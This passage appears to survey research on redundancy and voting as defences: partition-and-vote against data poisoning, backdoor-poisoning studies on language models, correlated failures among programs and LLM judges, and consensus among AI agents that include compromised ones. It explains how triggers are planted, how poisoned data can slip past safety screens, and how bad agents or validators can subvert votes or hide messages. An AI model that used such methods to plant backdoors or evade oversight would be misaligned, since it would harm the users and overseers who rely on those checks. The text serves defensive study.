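In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) trained each voting model on different data. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts based only on its content. The designer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. An opponent who adds or removes an example changes the training data of only one model. A simpler rule, such as cutting the dataset into consecutive blocks, would be unsafe because one extra example near the beginning could move many others into different blocks.

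Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image. The top answer gets 600 votes, the second gets 300, and other answers share the remaining 100. At worst, one poisoned example makes one model switch from the first answer to the second, which reduces the lead by two votes. After 149 such switches, the first answer still leads by 451 to 449, and a 150th produces a tie. The system therefore tolerates 149 added or removed examples, whatever they contain.

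Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another. The old and new versions may belong to different parts, so one alteration can affect two models. For the same vote, the guarantee covers only 74 altered examples.

The guarantee also requires deterministic training, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes in its description of the method. If training twice on the same data gave two different models, some votes could change without any poisoning, and the number of poisoned examples would no longer limit the number of changed votes.

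On the standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. For each of these test images, they proved that no such attack would change the model's correct answer. The other test images had weaker guarantees or none.

Protection of this kind lowers accuracy because each model trains on little data. To withstand 500 poisoned examples, the leading answer must be more than 1,000 votes ahead, which takes at least 1,001 models. If these models divide 60,000 training images among themselves, each gets about 60, or about six examples of each digit. This may be enough for digits, which are easy to recognise, but harder tasks need more data per model. Levine and Feizi note that an earlier method with a guarantee classified fewer than 60% of the digits correctly even without an attack.

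Splitting the training data among models weakens each model less if the opponent can change only the labels and not the images. Every model can then train on all the images without labels and use only its own part of the labels. Levine and Feizi found that this substantially increased the number of images they could certify.

Another refinement gives the models overlapping data. In an example from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), the designer splits the data into nine parts and gives each part to three of nine models. As with three models trained on separate parts, each model learns from about a third of the data, and a poisoned example reaches a third of the models. But the opponent can't choose the three affected models individually, and some of them may already be voting for a wrong answer, so part of the attack can be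 wasted.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if learning to answer correctly takes at least n clean examples, no method that trains on N examples can withstand more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, splitting the data among models and having them vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns from as few examples as the task allows. No defence could then give strong protection for a task that takes most of the available data to learn.

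### How many poisoned documents it takes

Most language models learn from text collected from the public web, where an opponent can plant documents. Earlier studies usually assumed that the opponent controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents matters far more than their percentage of the data.

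Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more data. They added poisoned documents to the training data to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A backdoored model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

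The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed. One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the poisoned examples.

The experiments covered only a few simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour might take more documents. In some experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor's effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers usually do before releasing a model.

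A corruption model that limits only the fraction of poisoned data can seem stricter than it is. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens, so a limit of 0.1% would allow 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the attack. That is roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed, and the same percentage would allow even more in a larger dataset. Theorems on robust aggregation also state their limits as a fraction, in their case of corrupt machines. They mostly bound the average error, which a rarely triggered backdoor hardly affects.

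The fraction of training data that is poisoned is more informative than the number of poisoned examples if the concern is the model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training data at random and measured perplexity on clean text. Perplexity rose approximately in proportion to a power of the corrupted fraction, with an exponent that depended on model size and training length. Some targeted attacks also depend on the fraction. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used training data to give models a hidden preference for a person, country or religion, and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

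Splitting the training data among several models and having them vote guarantees protection against a limited number of poisoned documents, but language models trained this way would have to be much smaller. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents with certainty requires a lead of more than 500 votes, so at least 501 models. If these models shared the 260 billion tokens, each would get about 519 million. That is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used. The models' answers would also have to be short or standardised enough to count as votes.

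The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document can take over a model, which seems far too pessimistic for these backdoors. If an opponent needs more than 100 documents per model, controlling three of five models would take more than 300. Five models might therefore give useful protection in practice, though each would be trained on only a fifth of the data. This estimate extrapolates from a simple backdoor and may not hold for other kinds.

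Developers can also try to find poisoned data before training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that have little effect alone can create a backdoor when the training set also includes clean, contrasting examples, so testing only the suspicious data may miss the danger. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write training data that passed an automated safety screen but still made a small model misaligned.

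Partition-and-vote can work without anyone recognising harmful data, because its proof assumes that a poisoned example can change one model's vote in any way. The proof also assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples, and a developer who collects text from the open web has no reliable way to establish that limit.

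## Experiments on whether copies fail together

A bug in a program is present in every copy of it, so three working machines running the same program all give the same wrong answer. Engineers have tried to avoid this with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and a voter compares the results. Early estimates of the benefit usually assumed that the programs would fail independently, as von Neumann had assumed for his gates.

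### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption statistically. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

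The students wrote their programs separately, with 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 output bits with those of a carefully tested reference program.

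The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Each shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the students can't simply have learned them from the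 same teachers.

Voting still reduced the average failure rate by a factor of nearly 20. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives the rate as 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have reduced the average to about 0.000001, a factor of more than 600.

### The objections

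The reply answers criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the students' programs in the experiment were small, casually written and poorly tested, and that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 admission tests, and that the resulting failure rates were far lower than any reported in the UCLA experiments. The main UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Two programs can fail on the same input even when their faults are different and in unrelated parts of the code. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, tested for independence and also rejected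 it.

The students' programs averaged 554 lines and UCLA's Pascal version had 1,288, both small by industrial standards. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

The objection that students are not professionals is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson mention a participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed on the same inputs as one by a student with none, but this is a single case. They limited their conclusion to the program they tested and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

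### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical model of this idea in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

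P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value expected if the programs fail independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, each program fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails with probability 0.001. Two programs fail together with probability 0.0001, which is 100 times the probability if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs fails with probability 0.00028, so a single program fails only 3.6 times as often as the vote.

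More versions would help in this example, because most programs get even the hard inputs right. But on any input where θ(x) is above ½, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With very many versions, the vote fails on exactly the inputs that most programs get wrong.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 admission tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected under independence. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average vote among three programs failed on 131. For 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples, the vote never failed.

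Joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with 10 times in 1986, yet voting helped much less. It cut failures by a factor of three, compared with nearly 20 for the students' programs. A joint failure can involve two programs or twenty, and a vote is more likely to go wrong when more programs fail. A vote among three can go wrong only on an input where at least two programs fail. There were 429 such inputs, and the average triple failed on almost a third of them, so a large share of the 48 programs must have failed on many of them. In 1986, 894 of the 1,255 joint failures involved only two or three programs.

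Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson, who wrote the specification, had found no ambiguity behind the shared faults in their own experiment. If a passage is ambiguous, the reference program implements only one reading of it, and some of the outputs counted as failures may be correct under another reasonable reading.

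### The effective number of votes

Correlated voters are worth fewer votes than their number suggests. Suppose N voters are wrong equally often and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always fail together. The share of voters who are wrong varies from question to question, with a variance equal to (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of a single vote. For n independent voters, the factor is 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

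n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters count as fewer than ten.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. More judges of the same kind could not raise this above 2.6.

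All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and 67.5% for the average model. If we treat each answer as either right or wrong, three independent judges of average quality would be right about 75% of the time. The panel was therefore more accurate than one average judge but less accurate than three independent ones, which fits the formula reasonably well.

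Rewording the question or making the models' answers more random barely changed the correlation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Kohli also tried established methods such as weighting the votes by accuracy. Those that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

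Some of this shared error probably comes from ambiguous sentences that people also disagree on. By the same formula, ten human annotators counted as between four and six votes, depending on the dataset. But when Kohli considered only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as 2.67 votes. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

### When every model is wrong

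A vote can't produce an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the fraction of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. Any method that outputs one member's answer is right at most 1 − β of the time, because every available answer to those questions is wrong. This limit applies to majority votes, *routers* (which choose a model for each question), and *cascades* (which pass a question to a stronger model if a cheaper one's answer seems unreliable).

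Researchers usually report the correlation between pairs of models, but β can't be worked out from it. Here is a version of Chen's example with two groups of three models and four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the first group | A, B | A, C | B, C | none |
| Wrong in the second group | D, E, F | D | E | F |

In both groups, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. The correlation is therefore 0 for every pair, and the formula gives three full votes for each group. But β is 0 in the first group and ¼ in the second.

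The majority is right on only one question in the first group and on three in the second, so the group with the higher ceiling has the less accurate vote. A majority vote of three independent models with the same error rate would be right half the time. When β is low, at least one model usually gives the right answer, but the voter may still not select it.

Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems with free-form answers. Every model was wrong on 17 of them, so β was 0.052 and no vote or router could have exceeded 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

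For comparison, Chen used a standard statistical model in which each result depends partly on chance and partly on a difficulty shared by all the models. Chen fitted the strength of the shared part to the pairwise data. The fit predicted a β of 0.021, or about 7 problems instead of 17. Using a separate correlation for each pair raised the prediction only to 0.023. The gap between prediction and data grew with the number of models, from nothing for two to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

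A likely explanation is that every model gets the same few questions wrong. Suppose these make up 5% of the questions, and each model independently gets 20% of the others wrong. Two models are then both wrong on 8.8% of questions. As more models are added, the share that all of them get wrong falls towards 5% but never below it, whereas the fitted model predicts that it keeps falling towards zero.

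These figures are based on only seventeen events, so their confidence intervals are wide. The 95% interval for β runs from 0.030 to 0.081, and the 90% interval for the factor of 2.5 from 1.7 to 3.4. A few mistakes in the answer key would also change the result noticeably. Chen left out models designed for extended reasoning, so today's best systems would probably miss fewer of these problems.

The other measurements depend heavily on the type of question:

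| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate-level science, free answers | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The last two rows use questions from the same test, and all 79 also appear in the multiple-choice version. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 18 models each pick one of four options at random, at least one is right 99.4% of the time. β would then be close to zero, but nobody could tell which model had the correct answer.

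A reader who can check answers can reach the ceiling, because one right answer is enough. A reader who can't check them may miss most of the possible gain. Chen tried four routers on a mixture of easier tests, and the best one closed 9% of the gap between the best single model and the ceiling, with a margin of error that included zero.

### Voting or the best single model

A majority vote is often less accurate than the best member of the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 90.5%. When models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

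The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten percentage points more accurate than the average model. Voting is therefore still a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since finding out requires questions with known answers. If the models' errors were independent, a majority of 15 models of this average quality would be right about 98% of the time.

Only five questions were missed by all 15 models. Manrique and colleagues found that one of these referred to a document the models had not received and another was ambiguous. Some of the apparent common failures may therefore be due to flaws in the test.

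Weak members can also lower a vote's accuracy. Chen tried every group of three from a set of 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the best of the three on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one.

The result is different when the members are about equally accurate. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples and 0.42 between different models, so three votes were equivalent to 1.15 independent votes from repeated samples and 1.63 from different models. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 random splits of the data. On mathematics, its advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

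Repeated samples are more useful for deciding when to pass a question to another model. Chen had a small model, GPT-5-nano, answer each question five times and treated disagreement among the samples as a sign of error. About 90% of the time, a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement among its samples than a randomly chosen right one. Passing the doubtful questions to Claude Opus 4.8 gave accuracy 11 points higher than passing it random questions at the same cost. The method can't catch an error that all five samples share.

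In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose diverse models without testing them on the task. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers of two models compress together. Texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To remove the effects of length and how often each character appears, they compared each result with the result for the same texts after shuffling their characters.

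After Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones than equally capable groups. This gain is worth having if it takes no extra resources, but it is far smaller than the gain independence would bring.

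### Better models or more different ones?

Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that each judge whether a claim is true. If the two accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

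p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term comes from individual error and the second from correlation. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. They then share an error on 4% + 5.8%, or 9.8%, of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving the individual error rates with ρ still at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. They read the verdicts with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. One reason is that some models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate. The accuracy of a model chosen to check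 another may therefore matter more than whether the two have different makers.

The same study found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. The researchers gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this check could prove an error rate of 2% to 11%. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

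### Failures that random tests miss

A test without any common failures doesn't rule them out. If n random questions produce none, we can be 95% confident only that β is below about 3/n. For the 130 multiple-choice science questions, the limit is 2.3%. Showing that β is below one in a million would take about three million questions, each with a known answer. Critical aircraft systems have an even stricter requirement of about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels.

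These studies also measure unintentional errors on inputs not chosen to cause failure. In the 1986 experiment, about one random input in 800 made two or more programs fail. An opponent who knew one such input could supply it every time. Protection against that opponent depends on whether a harmful input exists and how easily someone can find it, which an average failure rate doesn't measure.

A correlation measured on ordinary questions also can't rule out a shared backdoor. Three models trained on the same poisoned documents could have nearly independent errors on every test and still all fail when the trigger appears. Honest errors are sometimes split among different wrong answers, but an attacker who controls several voters can make them all give the same one. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, the judges did not all give the same wrong answer.

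## Experiments with groups of AI agents, some compromised

AI *agents* are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, often using tools and exchanging messages with one another. Some agents in a group may work against the rest, and each can influence what the others do. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the problem of making such a group more reliable than its members *reliability amplification*. He hoped to build a capable system out of many weaker agents. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad agent can spoil the result, the system fails nearly 10% of the time.

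In Christiano's corruption model, each agent is bad with small probability ε and otherwise behaves well on every input. A commenter objected that most agents might fail on some questions, in which case voting would make things worse. Christiano treated that as a separate problem.

### Approval voting

A majority vote needs matching answers, but two good plans for the same task are rarely identical. Christiano described a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks among the 100 at random. If the agents can't recognise one another's good answers, no way of combining their answers reduces the error rate below 1%.

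He suggested sampling three agents, letting them talk, and having each propose an action. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each agent is bad with probability ε, two of the three are bad with a probability of only about 3ε². Exactly one is bad with a probability of about 3ε, and if the good agents can't tell good proposals from bad, that agent's proposal wins a third of the time. The group then fails with a probability of about ε, the same as a single agent.

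The scheme therefore depends on good agents recognising good proposals better than chance. If ε is 1% and a lone bad agent wins 20% of the time instead of 33%, the group fails with probability 0.62%. If we treat each group of three as one agent and repeat the process, five rounds reduce the failure rate to about 0.08% but require 243 agents. Three voters with a one-bit answer reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.03% in a single vote.

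Long tasks are harder still, because a bad agent that wins 20% of votes has an 89% chance of winning at least once in ten steps. The first vote may also select an action that makes sense only as part of one agent's plan, and if that agent later fails, the others can't continue it. Christiano concluded that the agents would have to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue. He also assumed that their abilities were roughly equal. A much more capable bad agent could tilt the choice between two good agents' proposals towards the one with a flaw they can't see.

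### Voting on every step

Some tasks avoid both difficulties. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks.

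Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps sampling answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. If each answer is wrong with probability e, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote goes wrong with probability

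q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds with probability (1 − q)^s, so the longest task that succeeds with probability R has ln R / ln(1 − q) steps. For R close to 1, this is about (1 − R)/q. These are the longest tasks that succeed 99% of the time:

| Error rate per answer | One answer per step | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 7 steps | 65 steps |
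| 1% | 1 step | 98 steps | about 9,750 steps | about 965,000 steps |
| 0.1% | 10 steps | about 10,000 steps | about 10 million steps | about 10 billion steps |

Raising the required lead, k, by one vote multiplies the length of task that can be completed by about (1 − e)/e, where e is the chance that a single answer is wrong, while the number of answers needed per step grows only in proportion to k. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini and a lead of three votes, MAKER completed the million moves without an error.

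The formula assumes that the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one at every step. If the model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time at one of the million steps, the right answer would win that vote only 23% of the time, and the whole task would usually fail. The formula also assumes that errors on the same step are nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. But in the full run, when very long or badly formatted responses were counted, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts. MAKER discards such responses, which removed some of these shared errors, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

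The puzzle also has exactly one right move at each step once the strategy is fixed, and the next call needs only the position of the disks. The researchers supplied the strategy. The result therefore shows that voting can make executing a plan extremely reliable, but voting could not have corrected a bad plan given to every agent.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to business tasks such as checking invoices. Their system collects five answers to each step from several models and groups answers with similar meanings. The largest group wins if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise, the system collects up to 13 answers. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, independently, at least three of five are wrong 0.116% of the time. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million steps for the full system.

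Patel and colleagues treat model errors as non-adversarial and therefore plan for 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1. The smaller number would be enough even against malicious agents, because a single judge collects all the answers. The assumption matters because it lets them treat errors as independent and wrong answers as scattered. Under the 60% rule, three matching wrong answers out of five are accepted immediately, so collecting more answers helps only if the wrong ones differ.

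Some of Patel and colleagues' calculations are also wrong. At 3.4 errors per million steps, their formula gives a maximum of 294 steps for 99.9% reliability, not the 294,000 they state. They measured a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Their formula for correlated errors then gives a failure rate of at least 0.08 × 5%, or 0.4% per step, however many agents vote. At that rate, a task with more than two steps would succeed less than 99% of the time. To reach 3.4 errors per million with 13 voters, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005, but they put the tolerable limit for 11 voters at about 0.99.

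### Agents that have to agree

In MAKER, ordinary software counts the votes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) instead tests whether agents can reach agreement by talking to one another. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of these starting numbers. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without bad agents ended in valid agreement. The larger of two models succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of 16. With the larger model, merely mentioning in the prompt that bad agents might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

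Adding one to four bad agents to a group of eight good ones reduced success further. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong value. The stopping rule contributes to the timeouts because two thirds of all agents, good and bad, have to vote to stop. If there are four bad agents and they never vote to stop, all eight good agents have to.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar test with 15 good agents based on a smaller model. Classical theory guarantees that some method can cope with up to seven bad agents in addition to these 15. In one set of trials, the group agreed in seven of ten trials with no bad agents, one of ten with two, and three of ten with four. They then added a filter that removes the highest and lowest proposals, as many at each end as there are bad agents, before the model sees the rest. This raised the success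 rate to about 100%. The filter also worked when it removed six proposals at each end and fewer than six agents, or none, were bad.

A short conventional program could have solved this task. In both experiments, a bad agent sent the same number to everyone, so all the agents saw the same list. If each had taken the median, they would have agreed after one round, however many were bad. Conflicting messages are what make Byzantine agreement hard, and their absence helps to explain why the filter kept working with more than seven bad agents. The bad agents also pushed towards 0 or 50, the values the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a bad agent could evade the filter by staying within the range of honest proposals.

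The experiments therefore reveal more about the agents than about the limits of Byzantine agreement. Language models told to converge don't reliably follow a rule that would make them converge, so designers should implement that rule in ordinary code wherever possible.

### Validators that always approve or always refuse

Agents may also vote on whether to accept another agent's work. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) simulated panels of five validators without using real models. Up to five validators were compromised and approved everything, while each honest one judged correctly 70% of the time. When approval had to be unanimous, bad work passed 2.2% of the time with three compromised validators and 14.8% of the time with four.

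An error rate of 30% would seem to imply 9% and 30%. The published results fit a simulation in which an honest validator that sees bad work blocks it 70% of the time, issues a mere warning 15% of the time and approves it 15% of the time. With three compromised validators, bad work then passes if both honest ones approve, which has probability 0.15², or 2.25%. With four, it passes 15% of the time. The same rates let us calculate the other cases:

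| Compromised validators | Bad work passes if all five must approve | Bad work passes if three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.56% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 2.25% | 9% |
| 4 | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The low figures for unanimity depend on the honest validators making independent errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured between language models, two honest validators would both approve bad work 7.2% of the time instead of 2.25%. Unanimity also rejects a lot of good work. If five honest validators each approve good work 70% of the time, all five approve it only 17% of the time.

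A compromised validator can also refuse everything. In the simulation, one such validator stopped all work under each of the four voting rules, because a "blocker" verdict overrides the vote. Prifti and colleagues defend the override by arguing that a refusal is visible and a person can review it, while a false approval may go unnoticed. That seems reasonable if refusals are rare, but an attacker could cause them constantly.

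Without the override, the designer could choose the threshold. If k of n validators must approve, an attacker needs k of them to force an approval and n − k + 1 to force a refusal. These two numbers always add to n + 1. For five validators, they are 5 and 1 under unanimity, 4 and 2 if four must approve, and 3 and 3 under a simple majority.

### When only some of the models are safe

Validators have to recognise bad work, which may be impossible if a model has hidden a secret message in an image or a subtle flaw in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that compares how likely each model was to produce an output, without inspecting the output itself.

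Suppose at least s of k models are safe, but nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates the probability that each model gives to this answer. It accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it *abstains*, giving no answer.

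For example, suppose at least two of three models are safe. If all three give an ordinary answer, with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.015/0.02, or 75%. If the third model is compromised and gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.9, while the other two give it one in a billion, the algorithm accepts it only about three times in a billion. The models' answers don't have to match, which removes one of the obstacles that Christiano described. But in his example with 99 good answers and one bad one, all the models give the bad answer the same 1% probability, so the risk of a bad answer stays at 1%.

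Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever counts as unsafe and whatever the other models do. This bound holds even for s = 1, but then a single bad model can force the algorithm to abstain every time. They also prove a limit on abstention, which requires a safe majority whose likely answers overlap. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. To bring this limit below 1%, R must be at least 44, and the safety guarantee then allows up to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

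Independently trained models can overlap so little on long texts that the algorithm would almost always abstain, so the method is better suited to short or tightly specified answers. It also needs accurate probabilities. If the compromised model falsely reported the same one-in-a-billion probability for its harmful answer as the other models, the ratio would be 1 and the algorithm would accept the answer. Whoever runs the procedure therefore has to draw the samples and compute the probabilities on trusted equipment, without relying on each model's provider.

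In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues combined two ordinary copies of an image generator with a third source that hid a 67-bit number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials at each value of R from 1 to 4, and abstentions fell from 37% to zero as R rose. With so few trials, these results are consistent with the predicted abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. This was an easy case, because the two safe sources were the same model and overlapped completely. The guarantee also applies to each answer separately. At R = 4, each answer can leak up to about 2.3 bits, so 29 answers might leak the whole number.

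*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains and tries to identify unsafe models from its record of acceptance probabilities. Kalai and colleagues' analysis suggests that never abstaining may weaken the safety guarantee. The best possible general guarantee for a method that always answers gets weaker as the models' overlap shrinks, and disappears when there is no overlap. Such a method therefore has to accept more risk or make further assumptions about the models.

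### When agents pass a compromise on

The guarantees for a fixed number of bad members, f or k − s, assume that good members stay good, which may not be true of agents that read one another's messages. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups of seven, with four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary. Under an earlier method, CP-WBFT, agents give more weight to answers whose senders report high confidence. The adversary sent wrong answers and always reported full confidence.

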